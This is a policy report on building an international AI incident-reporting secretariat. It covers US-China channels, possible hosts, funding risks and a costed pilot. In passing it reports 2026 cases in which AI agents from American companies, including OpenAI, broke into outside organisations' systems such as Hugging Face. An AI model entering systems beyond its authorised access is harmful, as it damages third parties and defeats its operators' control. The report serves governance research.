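In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord does not require them to report these problems to a regulator and sets no deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report AI incidents, but it is not a regulator, and another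 body would have to make its recommendations binding.

China's difficulty is different because it has no single specialised body like CAISI. Its government has wide power over technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But the Cyberspace Administration shares oversight with ministries for industry and science, the national planning commission and other agencies. According to Lee and Hedlin, many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its logs.

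Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make testing of frontier models compulsory and to set rules for outside auditors. An industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors. China would need to divide the work more clearly, with the cyberspace regulator setting the reporting rules and technical bodies developing the tests. They suggest China's Z.ai-Concordia framework, which sorts models by how safe they are to publish, as a possible template. Developers can release "green" models in full and "yellow" ones with limited access, but must hold back "red" ones for review. Shared categories like these could help a foreign official understand a short warning.

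Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks how either government could assure the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state data centre in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face, and Beijing had used the channel on 11 July to ask what was happening. OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, so for nine days an honest American official could have said only that the government had not ordered an attack.

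That answer would still have been useful. The question might also have led OpenAI to search its logs sooner, if the official had known which companies to call. Lee and Hedlin's argument is therefore weaker for emergencies than for routine reports. Officials can use a channel to ask an urgent question before either country has a good reporting law, but a secretariat could not use it to find patterns across many small incidents.

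Developers could avoid part of the problem by sending notices directly to an international office. American companies are free to start with information that is not secret or subject to export controls. Chinese companies would probably want official approval first, and with several agencies involved, they may not know whose approval they need.

### What rivals fear from each other

Even a well-informed government has reasons to withhold information. An incident report shared between the United States and China may reveal a weakness in software that both countries use, or show how closely the sender watches its own networks. Both governments also have uses for newly discovered software flaws. The United States has a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose and which to keep for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to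 the industry ministry within 48 hours. An American developer that describes an unrepaired flaw to a Chinese company must assume that the Chinese state could soon know about it, and Chinese developers have similar reasons for caution.

The other deterrent is fear of blame. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent, in the CNBC interview where he announced the military understanding, called Chinese models dangerous and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from them. His claim is hard to reconcile with the best-documented cases of 2026, in which American companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. A Chinese official who then reported an incident would give the United States evidence for its accusation. An American official who admitted that a US company's agent had entered a Chinese network would take a similar risk.

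How much a government loses depends on what it shares. Advice on how to test whether a model obeys a shutdown command reveals very little, and Bessent already expects the two countries to discuss testing. Admitting that an agent came from a domestic company is embarrassing, but the government does not have to explain how the agent works. Test results for unreleased models and details of unrepaired flaws are much more valuable to an adversary, so a secretariat should not expect either government to share them.

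### A direct line or a neutral office?

When one government suspects an attack, it needs an answer from somebody who can speak for the other government, which no international office can do. The two governments can also talk faster and more discreetly than a large group, and both have already accepted the idea of a bilateral line. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so his administration would probably support a bilateral line more readily than a new international body.

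In the model, with only two participants and with *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 as before, each side will accept a loss of up to about half of *b*. That is too little to sustain routine reporting between rivals. But *b* would be enormous if one message could stop a country from retaliating against an attack that nobody had ordered. A direct line therefore suits rare, dangerous misunderstandings better than everyday reporting.

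Direct lines also fail when relations are bad, which is when governments most need them. China suspended regular maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, the talks resumed only in April 2024. During that gap, in February 2023, the US military shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The talks survived, and officials from both countries met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, but a 20-month break would be very long in AI.

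A neutral office could keep forwarding technical warnings even when two of its members were not speaking to each other. It could also remove the sender's name, so that Chinese engineers could check for a weakness without learning which American company had found it. It would also serve organisations that a channel between China and the United States would not have helped. Many of those affected in 2026, including the Australian government and UNCTAD, were in neither country.

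Neutrality would be difficult to establish, because China objects to AI groupings that it sees as closed. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "exclusive" groups and divisions along ideological lines, VOA reports. China does not belong to NAAIMES, so an office built on it would probably meet the same objection. An office hosted by China would have little chance of getting reports from American developers. Any office that held sensitive reports from both countries would attract both countries' intelligence services, which is another reason for it to hold few technical details.

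The two arrangements can divide the work without sharing staff or files. In the imagined attack on the Chinese data centre, Washington could use the direct line to tell Beijing that no one had ordered the attack and, once OpenAI knew, whose agents were responsible. The neutral office would tell other developers and governments which weakness to check for, after the software's maintainers had a chance to fix it.

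## What happens when mandates and funding differ?

A neutral office would need a host. The four plausible candidates are the UN office that serves its new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, the OECD, NAAIMES and the European AI Office. A good host would have both the United States and China as members, a mandate to handle incidents, a secure way to hold confidential reports, and money to spare. None of the four has all of these.

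### What each host could offer

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and summarise existing research, mainly in one annual report. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits both to non-military AI and requires the Secretary-General to find staff for them "within existing resources and mandates". States, companies and foundations may also make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

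These terms hardly changed during the negotiations. A June draft already required the Secretary-General to work within existing resources (United Nations, 2025). A later draft added the rule about public gifts and named the inter-agency AI group as a source of help (United Nations, 2025).

The UN's great advantage is that every country belongs to it. But the resolution gives the panel and the Dialogue no role in incident reporting and contains no rules on confidential data. The panel could set up a working group to study published incidents, but a reporting system would probably need another vote, and votes on AI are contested. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Assembly may also reconsider both bodies at a review in the session that begins in September 2027, so a developer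 would be sending its records to a host with an uncertain future.

The limit to non-military AI would also be hard to apply. If an AI agent entered the computers of a commercial port that a navy also uses, it might be days before anyone knew whether the agent had reached military systems. Meanwhile, a UN office would have to decide whether it was allowed to help.

The OECD already has incident definitions, a reporting form and a news monitor. It has 38 member countries, and 44 countries take part in its Global Partnership on AI, but China is in neither group. Members pay assessed contributions for the OECD's core work and add voluntary contributions for particular projects. The OECD has experience handling confidential government documents but has no laboratory for testing models.

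The OECD's AI work is vulnerable because it depends on continued political interest. The organization runs a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers describe how they manage risks. An updated version of the framework came out in May 2026, but Brookings notes that the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they adopted in June.

NAAIMES has the best technical staff for comparing evaluations. However, it works on measurement, China is not a member, and it has announced no common budget or confidentiality rules. If the British coordinator kept a shared file of incidents, British law would govern access to it.

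The European AI Office has the strongest powers. It is part of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025. It can demand documents from developers, test their models and seek fines, though its officials must protect trade secrets. But the AI Act does not cover AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and the office exists to enforce European law. A company would be wary of volunteering a near miss to an office that could fine it. Aviation solved this problem by moving its voluntary reports from the regulator to NASA.

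| Host | Members | Subject limits | Confidential data | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN office for the panel and Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Non-military AI; research summaries and discussion | No provision in the 2025 resolution | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |
| OECD | 38 countries; 44 in its AI partnership | Policy, definitions and voluntary reporting | Can restrict documents; would need rules for company reports | Assessed and voluntary contributions, mostly for other subjects |
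| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU | Measurement and evaluation | Each member's own law | No common budget announced |
| European AI Office | The EU's 27 countries | Enforcement of the AI Act; no purely military or national security uses | Legal duty to protect it and power to demand it | EU budget |

The OECD could start an incident register soonest, and NAAIMES could best judge test results, but splitting the work between them would leave China out of both. Moving everything to the UN would include China, but the secretariat would then depend on the host with the narrowest mandate for this work.

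### What the Security Council heard

Governments could change these mandates, and in the autumn of 2026 many asked for more cooperation. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, called by France, which held the Council's presidency. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the invited speakers requested.

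Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. He also asked for international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share new threats.

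Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would need ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents significant to global security.

Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, all asked for work that a secretariat could do, but they differed on how much. Amodei's threshold would probably exclude most near misses and the thousands of visits to UNCTAD's statistics site, while Altman's classification system could include them. Delangue went further and suggested making companies share full traces of their agents' actions. Those traces would be very useful to engineers, but a small office would struggle to store them safely. Xinhua's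 account doesn't mention any of the speakers offering to pay for the work.

The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An office that collects reports need not govern anyone, but its founders would have to convince the US government that it would not become a regulator.

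### What the three declarations asked for

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It seeks mandatory testing by companies before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators to assess the risks. It also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Its boldest request is that UN member states explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

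The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September named leaders from 20 states and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not on it. By 20 November, the total had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed and more cautious. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the wording becomes weaker as the subject gets closer to incidents. The signatories "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and they are "committed" to information sharing and early warning in general. But on a joint arrangement for incidents, they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

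That wording does not create a secretariat or commit anyone to creating one. A negotiator could still use it, because the same sentence mentions agreed incident categories, timely reports of serious cyber and AI control incidents, and "precursor signals" of serious harm, which could include near misses. The sentence also covers sharing among companies, among governments, and between the two.

The Paris Call gives NAAIMES a possible role in making evaluations more comparable and accessible. The signatories could not simply assign it that work, because only four of the network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) were among the nine states that the Government of the Netherlands listed as signing on 9 November. The September list included five members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission's president, the EU. The United States and South Korea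 were on neither list.

Counts of the Paris signatories differ. The Dutch government listed nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies the next day. By 20 November a UN official put the total at 17 states and ten developers, and three days later President Emmanuel Macron said 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed when Stanciuc wrote, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text lacked means of enforcement. Macron has since suggested enforcing it by making market access conditional on agreement to its principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

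The third declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, came out of a summit in Barbados on 23 November. In it, the UN and Barbados asked governments to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted the framework within a year and thought that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

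| | Call for Control | Paris Call | Bridgetown Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backers | 20 states and the Commission's president (21 September); 32 states and the Commission (20 November) | Nine states and nine companies (9 November); 17 states and ten developers (20 November) | The UN and Barbados as hosts; formal endorsements still open |
| Notable absentees | US, China, UK and France (21 September) | US, China, Google and Meta (10 November) | No evidence of US or Chinese commitments |
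| On incidents | Share reports of serious ones | Align categories, share timely information, explore a mechanism | Report serious ones across borders |
| On a new body | Explore an institution with power to set standards | Strengthen existing arrangements first | Discuss a framework with independent oversight |
| Money for a secretariat | None | None | None |

The Bridgetown Call mentions money, but for a different purpose. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help poorer countries with skills and computing. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the fund is seeking about $3 billion in initial pledges, but that the declaration names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments. Nobody has said that the fund could pay for an incident desk, even if donors fill it.

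A diplomat could also cite the three texts in favour of different hosts: the September declaration for a new UN institution, the Paris text for NAAIMES and existing incident teams, and the Bridgetown text for national systems under a UN framework. None of the texts settles who should act first.

### Tasks without money

Governments used the phrase "within existing resources" for the panel and the Dialogue. In 1999 the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines UN spending for the General Assembly, warned that this phrase harmed the work it was attached to and advised governments to avoid it.

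Governments keep saying that new work will need no extra money because this gets resolutions passed. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, the Secretary-General has to estimate the cost of any resolution that requires spending, and a committee then has to consider where the money will come from. Agreeing that the work will cost nothing extra avoids an argument over funding, but officials then have to stop doing something else to make time for it.

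The panel had no funding, and the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it by drawing on the inter-agency AI group, which had no budget either.

Even so, the panel published briefs in September and November 2026, and the Dialogue has held its first full session. Volunteers can write reports when they have time, but a phone line for urgent incidents needs someone on duty at weekends.

The Dialogue might still settle some of the groundwork cheaply. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has proposed that governments agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 session. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May. The session's co-chairs have to seek common understandings among all member states, and the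 Center points out that universal membership gives the process legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

### When existing resources shrink

A promise to use existing resources provides less support when those resources are falling. UN member states owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget at the end of 2025, and the United States owed by far the most. In January 2026, Secretary-General Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse". The General Assembly had already cut the 2026 regular budget to $3.45 billion, and the UN Secretariat was abolishing about 2,900 posts.

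The UN's financial rules make the effects of late payment worse. If the Secretariat spends less than its budget, it must credit the difference to members, even when it underspent because members had not paid. It can therefore owe governments money that it never received.

Funding shortages would weaken an AI secretariat in the UN in small ways before anyone formally closed it. A hiring freeze might leave a security engineer's post empty, or a department might recall an official it had lent for two days a week. Even assessed contributions for a specific treaty do not prevent such shortages, as the biological weapons unit found in 2017.

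The OECD and the EU pay their staff more reliably, but they also have to choose which subjects to fund. In practice, it matters most whether any host would protect this office in a bad year. Unlike a general promise of "support", a commitment to a fixed number of posts for a fixed period would settle this.

### Depending on one donor

The World Health Organization (WHO) shows what can happen when a large donor leaves. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the United States, WHO's largest government donor, and it took effect a year later. WHO cut its proposed budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced staff at its headquarters and around the world.

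WHO survived because it had nearly 200 other members and a legal right to contributions from them. A secretariat with six staff and one patron would have neither. If the patron paid four of the salaries and then withdrew, the secretariat would probably have to stop night cover and the analysis of past incidents immediately, even if it formally continued to exist.

A dominant donor also has influence while it keeps funding a secretariat. Suppose one AI company paid half of a secretariat's costs, and the secretariat then had to warn others about that company's model. Even if it did so promptly, competitors would wonder whether it had softened the wording. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI modalities resolution count* raises a similar concern about voluntary funds for AI at the UN, and calls for rules to stop rich sponsors, particularly technology companies, from using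 their money to gain political influence or privileged access.

The resolution on the panel partly addresses this problem. It requires panel members to disclose financial and other conflicts of interest, and it requires donors' gifts to be public. These rules only let readers see that a conflict exists. The resolution does not cap any one donor's share of funding or bar gifts from developers whose models the panel discusses.

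### What earmarking does

Donors can also influence an organisation by choosing which of its jobs to pay for. Erin Graham's *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces how this happened at the UN. Governments decide together how to spend assessed contributions, but a donor can settle the purpose of an earmarked gift directly with the staff, which leaves the governing body much less say. Graham argues that rules which once looked minor made this possible, and that control moved from the membership to individual donors as earmarked gifts grew.

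Earmarking also seems to affect how well projects work. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, examined World Bank projects with different amounts of earmarked money, then extended the analysis to other organisations. More earmarking was associated with higher costs and poorer project performance. They attribute much of this to the extra supervision and reporting that donors require. Donors may also earmark money for more difficult projects, which would make the effect hard to measure exactly.

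WHO's work on polio shows how earmarking can distort priorities even when the cause is good. Polio eradication made up about a fifth of WHO's budget for 2018–19, and donors earmarked most of that money. In some African countries, staff paid by the polio programme also watched for other diseases. As polio money declined, WHO had to plan for losing this wider surveillance, because no donor had funded it separately.

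A government worried about biological weapons might pay an AI secretariat for warnings about them, and developers might fund work on model theft because they are its victims. There is no obvious donor for keeping the contact list up to date, telling a foreign hospital that an AI agent had entered its network, or answering the telephone at night. A secretariat that accepted every earmarked offer could end up with several specialists but no staff to receive incident reports.

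Earmarking does help a new body, however, because a cautious finance ministry may agree to pay for a one-year reporting trial even if it would refuse to join an open-ended organisation. Earmarking does less damage if members first pay for the basic service together and then use earmarked gifts for additions.

### Who pays when everyone benefits?

Governments may leave others to fund the basic service because a warning about a common weakness also helps countries that paid nothing. Economists call this free-riding. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains that one member of a group may still pay for everyone if it values the result enough to be better off paying alone than going without.

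Suppose an office costs $2 million a year and is worth $3 million to the United Kingdom and $500,000 to each of nine other members. The British government gains even if it pays the whole bill, so the others have little reason to contribute. If a new British government values the office at only $1.5 million, the office is still worth $6 million to the group, three times its cost. But no member would pay for it alone, so it closes unless the members agree to share the bill.

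The International AI Safety Report is a partial example. More than 30 countries back it, but a UK government institute provides its secretariat. The United Kingdom gains influence and expertise in return, so the other countries are not simply exploiting it. Still, the report's future depends heavily on decisions in London.

A secretariat should warn every government and reserve extra benefits, such as training or a seat on the steering group, for members that contribute staff or money. This is better than cutting off governments that don't contribute, which would leave some victims without a warning.

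### Unequal institutes with different jobs

Splitting the costs among NAAIMES members would also be complicated. The American institute has a budget of about $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the British one. The British economy is much smaller, so relative to national income the United Kingdom spends more than 40 times as much on its institute. The American government also has AI expertise in its national laboratories and intelligence agencies, which the institute's budget does not cover.

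If the network set fees by the size of each member's economy, as the Financial Action Task Force does, the United States would pay nearly half. For an office costing $2 million, its share would be around $900,000, or 6% of its institute's budget. The British share would be about $120,000, or about 0.1% of its institute's budget. If fees were based on the institutes' budgets instead, the United Kingdom would pay six times as much as the United States, which British taxpayers might reasonably question.

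Equal payments of $200,000 each would be simple, but hard for members such as Kenya to afford. Contributions in kind are easier to agree on but, as in the joint tests, they give more control to the institutes with computing power. Even a rich country may find it difficult to lend an experienced tester for long, since Canada's government promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years.

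The institutes also have different mandates. When the United Kingdom changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute concentrates on security and voluntary standards. The European AI Office must also consider fundamental rights, because the AI Act protects them.

Suppose a model used by banks in several countries systematically rejects loan applications from one ethnic group. European officials may consider this a serious incident. The British institute might reasonably reply that the case belongs to another regulator, and the American one might have no instructions to examine it. To accept the report, their secretariat would need the right contact in each country, often someone outside the institute. If it refused the report, European members would be paying for a system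 that ignored some of their legal duties.

The office could avoid this by starting with incidents that all its members recognise, such as an agent entering an outside computer system. Guterres took a similar approach to standards in Bridgetown. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted comparable assessments and common terms without a single model for every country. With such a narrow start, however, victims of discrimination or fraud would see an international "AI incident" office that did not handle their cases, so its name and public material should make the limits clear.

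### Is a small, unfunded body easier to accept?

Supporters of a modest office can reply that the alternative to accepting these problems is having no office at all. Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal, in *Organization without delegation* (2013), studied informal intergovernmental groups, which meet regularly but have no treaty and little or no secretariat. They argue that governments choose such groups when they want speed, flexibility and close control over information. Governments discussing a new technology that may have military uses could plausibly want these things.

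Recent experience with AI supports the claim about speed. Governments agreed in May 2024 to link their safety institutes in a network, which had met and completed a joint testing pilot by November. The UN panel took longer. Governments decided to create it in September 2024, agreed on its terms 11 months later and appointed its members in February 2026. The comparison makes the network look better than it should, because it had only ten members and could use existing institutes. But a small secretariat would have the same advantages.

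A limited mandate can also make participation less threatening. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, presented the proposed Bridgetown framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, Global Issues reports. An American administration suspicious of global governance may still object to such a framework, but it would have less to object to than with an institution that has inspectors. China could send a technical expert to compare incident forms without allowing foreign access to its laboratories.

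In *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* (2021), Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude argue that informal bodies cost less to create, run and change, but are also easier to leave. A government that has built no offices and signed no treaty can stop attending without much embarrassment.

A government may withdraw from an international body even if that body has little power. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. They included UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans, which cannot compel governments to act, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a voluntary network that helps countries improve their computer security. The AI institutes' network was not on the list. Its work to improve measurement was useful to American industry and compatible with American policy, which probably protected it more than its small size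 did. Even so, the United States had missed the network's latest joint test.

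## What would a workable design look like, and what would it cost?

The AI institutes had no secretariat when they first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. British and American officials arranged meetings and passed on information alongside their other work. Shortly before that meeting, three think tanks published advice on organising the network, and much of it applies to any AI secretariat.

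### What the published designs recommend

*Safer together*, which The Future Society wrote for the OECD's AI site, compares three structures:

- Members could take turns running the secretariat, as G7 countries do. This shares out the work and the influence, but each new host can change the priorities, and knowledge gets lost between hosts.
- One country could house a permanent office. This is steadier and makes use of existing staff and contacts, but other members may suspect the office of serving its host.
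- An international organisation such as the UN or the OECD could host it. This would bring legal immunity, links to countries without an institute and a way to charge members according to GDP. However, decisions would be slower, and developers might find it harder to share models.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a mixed arrangement. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold a few permanent posts, and one to three other members would rotate in. Contributions could be voluntary at first and set by a formula later.

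The proposal also includes three tiers of membership. Countries with an institute would be core members, with votes and full access to shared resources. Countries with newer AI safety programmes would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and other bodies would be observers. China could become an associate, or individual Chinese research centres could become observers, so that members could cooperate with them on some subjects without sharing everything.

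The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) with financial support from Microsoft. The paper recommends giving members a say in proportion to the money, time and expertise they contribute. This would encourage members to invest, but it would also give the largest donor control over a body that needs to look neutral.

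The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023, have similar problems. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping a small core team from one summit to the next and letting each host appoint the rest of the staff. It says a fully independent secretariat would need complex negotiations and could make the series less flexible. Some governments might also distrust a secretariat that belonged to an organisation they had not joined, such as the OECD in China's case.

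Eighteen months later, the summits still had only an ad hoc secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update from the Oxford Martin School, again called for a more durable one. It also called for coordinated agendas between hosts, technical meetings to complement the summits, and a separate track for frontier AI so that the subject would still receive attention as attendance grew. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* likewise attributed poor continuity between hosts to the lack of a central secretariat.

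### What the network's change of focus has overtaken

The 2024 plans gave the institutes' network a role in handling incidents. *Safer together* envisaged emergency communication and rapid joint responses, and Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a standing group to monitor AI harms. But since December 2025 the network has concentrated on what UK AISI calls the science that underpins AI evaluation, so an incident desk would now need a separate mandate.

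The idea of a permanent British and American core is also out of date. The United Kingdom coordinates the network alone, and the United States missed the network's latest joint test. In 2024 the US government sought an extra $47.7 million for its institute and related AI work, according to CSIS. Two years later the institute's entire budget was less than a third of that, and far smaller than the British institute's. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, contrasts these budgets with the number of notable models each country's developers released in 2025, which was 59 for the United States and one for the United Kingdom. If members' influence depended on their institutes' budgets, the country with most of the developers would have little say.

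Other recommendations have lasted better. CSIS recommended that the institutes develop a common approach to testing, and the institutes published their first joint guidance in July 2026. Tiered membership has not been tried, but it could still help a new office include China and the developers.

### A two-year pilot with eight staff

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, urged other leaders on 28 October 2026 to start with something practical instead of an elaborate new architecture. He wanted to use a pilot to find out what works before governments consider a wider framework, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. A minimal secretariat could begin as a two-year pilot with four paid staff, four secondees and a roster of part-time duty officers.

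Singapore would be a sensible host, although it has not offered. Its institute has led joint tests, and in 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. But Wong spoke of a pilot among "like-minded" countries and parties, which could exclude China. The founding document should therefore open membership to any government that accepts the confidentiality rules. Switzerland, the host of the 2027 AI summit, would be an alternative, though it has no institute in the network.

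The host would provide offices, a payroll and a legal identity. Governments that contributed money or staff would elect a steering group and appoint the director, so that the host could not run the office alone. One seat would go to a country without an institute. Developers would attend as non-voting observers.

The paid staff would be a director, an incident lead, a security engineer and an officer responsible for contacts and records. They would stay for the whole pilot to preserve institutional memory. National institutes would lend two incident analysts and two testing specialists for at least a year each.

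Each participating government and developer would name two contacts and provide a telephone number staffed at all hours. A country without an AI institute could use its cybersecurity response team. This would fit the Paris Declaration, which says that rapid alerts should build on existing incident-response arrangements.

### Who would answer at night?

Staffing one desk around the clock for a year takes 8,736 hours (52 weeks × 168 hours). If a full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays and training, the office would need about five people for that desk alone. At $300,000 per post, they would cost about $1.5 million a year.

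Borrowed staff in three time zones could do the job during their own working day. Singapore, London and Canada's west coast are about eight hours apart for much of the year. Officers in Singapore and London could each work nine to five, and an officer in Ottawa could work noon to eight, which is nine to five on the west coast. With four trained officers in each country, each would be on duty one week in four and would do their usual work until a call came in.

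Duty officers would confirm urgent notices, pass them on, and wake the incident lead if necessary, but they would not investigate. A Chinese company might hesitate to call a British or Canadian government employee, so it should also have a direct line to the paid staff. Those staff could not cover every night, so the problem would remain until a country that China trusted took one of the shifts.

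### What the test registry would contain

The registry would list tests, and the results would stay with whoever ran them. An institute or developer would enter the model version, the risk it tested for, the method and the dates. It could make the entry public, restrict it to participants or seal it. A sealed entry would show participants only that somebody had tested a model for a particular type of risk.

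Suppose Japan's institute plans to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks and finds a sealed entry for the same model and risk. It asks the office to contact the other tester, which turns out to be Canada's institute. The two institutes can then share their results, divide the remaining work or repeat each other's tests on purpose. The office does not need to see the results. Unreleased models would appear under code names, because competitors could otherwise infer from a registry entry that a launch was near.

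The public entries could also serve as an index to the shared repository that the Paris signatories agreed to create. Their declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, suggests that the repository include benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and methods for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

### Rules for confidentiality and leaving

Adan, Guest and Araujo write that institutes can share evaluation software, incident definitions and advice on setting up an institute with little risk. Institutes may need to protect details of a model's architecture and techniques for getting better performance from it, which could help a rival build a stronger system. The three advise against giving the whole network unreleased models or sensitive company data. Companies might stop cooperating with individual institutes if they expected every member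 to see the results, particularly as one member, the European AI Office, can regulate them.

The pilot could apply that advice through a few rules:

- The office does not accept model weights (the files needed to run a model), private test questions or instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw.
- Senders mark each report under the Traffic Light Protocol.
- Secondees see only the cases assigned to them and may not pass reports to their own governments.
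- The office records every time someone opens a report, and an outside auditor checks those records each year.
- The host promises in law that its police, intelligence services and courts will not seize the office's files.

The secondee rule would be the hardest to enforce, because a government could pressure an employee who expected to return home. Keeping the most sensitive details out of the files would protect those details better than a signed promise would.

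Employees who want to report their own company need a different channel. The office should refer them to the confidential whistleblower channels that the Paris signatories promised.

A government would give a year's notice before withdrawing money or staff, while a developer could leave at any time. A departing member would lose access to the files on the day it left, have to delete the reports it had received and remain bound by the confidentiality rules. It could withdraw its own detailed reports, but the office would keep an anonymous summary so it could still recognise a repeated fault. Former members would still get a warning if an AI agent entered their systems. Contracts could make these rules binding on developers, but without a treaty the office would mostly have to rely on governments to keep their word.

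### What the pilot would cost

Including travel and administration, the Financial Action Task Force spent about €240,000 per employee in 2024, not counting its eight secondees, and the Financial Stability Board spent about CHF 400,000 per staff member in 2025–26. At recent exchange rates, $300,000 per post is between these two figures.

The yearly budget below is illustrative arithmetic. The amounts other than staff costs are assumptions, and no host has quoted a price.

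| Item | Cash | Work in kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four paid staff at $300,000 | $1,200,000 | |
| Secure systems and security audit | $300,000 | |
| Exercises, translation and travel for poorer members | $150,000 | |
| Legal advice | $100,000 | |
| Reserve of 10% | $175,000 | |
| Four secondees at $300,000 | | $1,200,000 |
| Duty officers, equal to about 1.3 posts | | $390,000 |
| Registry entries by ten institutes, equal to one post | | $300,000 |
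| Offices and payroll services | | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,925,000** | **$2,090,000** |

The estimate for duty officers assumes calls take a quarter of their time on duty. The registry estimate allows each institute half a day a week. The estimates exclude computing for safety tests, because institutes would pay for their own.

An office "without its own funding" would therefore use about $4 million in resources a year, of which slightly less than half would have to be cash. That total is plausible given that NASA's reporting system for American railways costs about $3 million a year. But pay levels could change it considerably; at the Financial Stability Board's rate, the four paid posts alone would cost CHF 1.6 million.

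The travel money would help officials from poorer countries attend exercises. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister called for a trust fund to help governments and researchers with less money take part in the UN's talks. If donors created one, it could also pay for some of this travel.

### What would stop if the largest contributor left?

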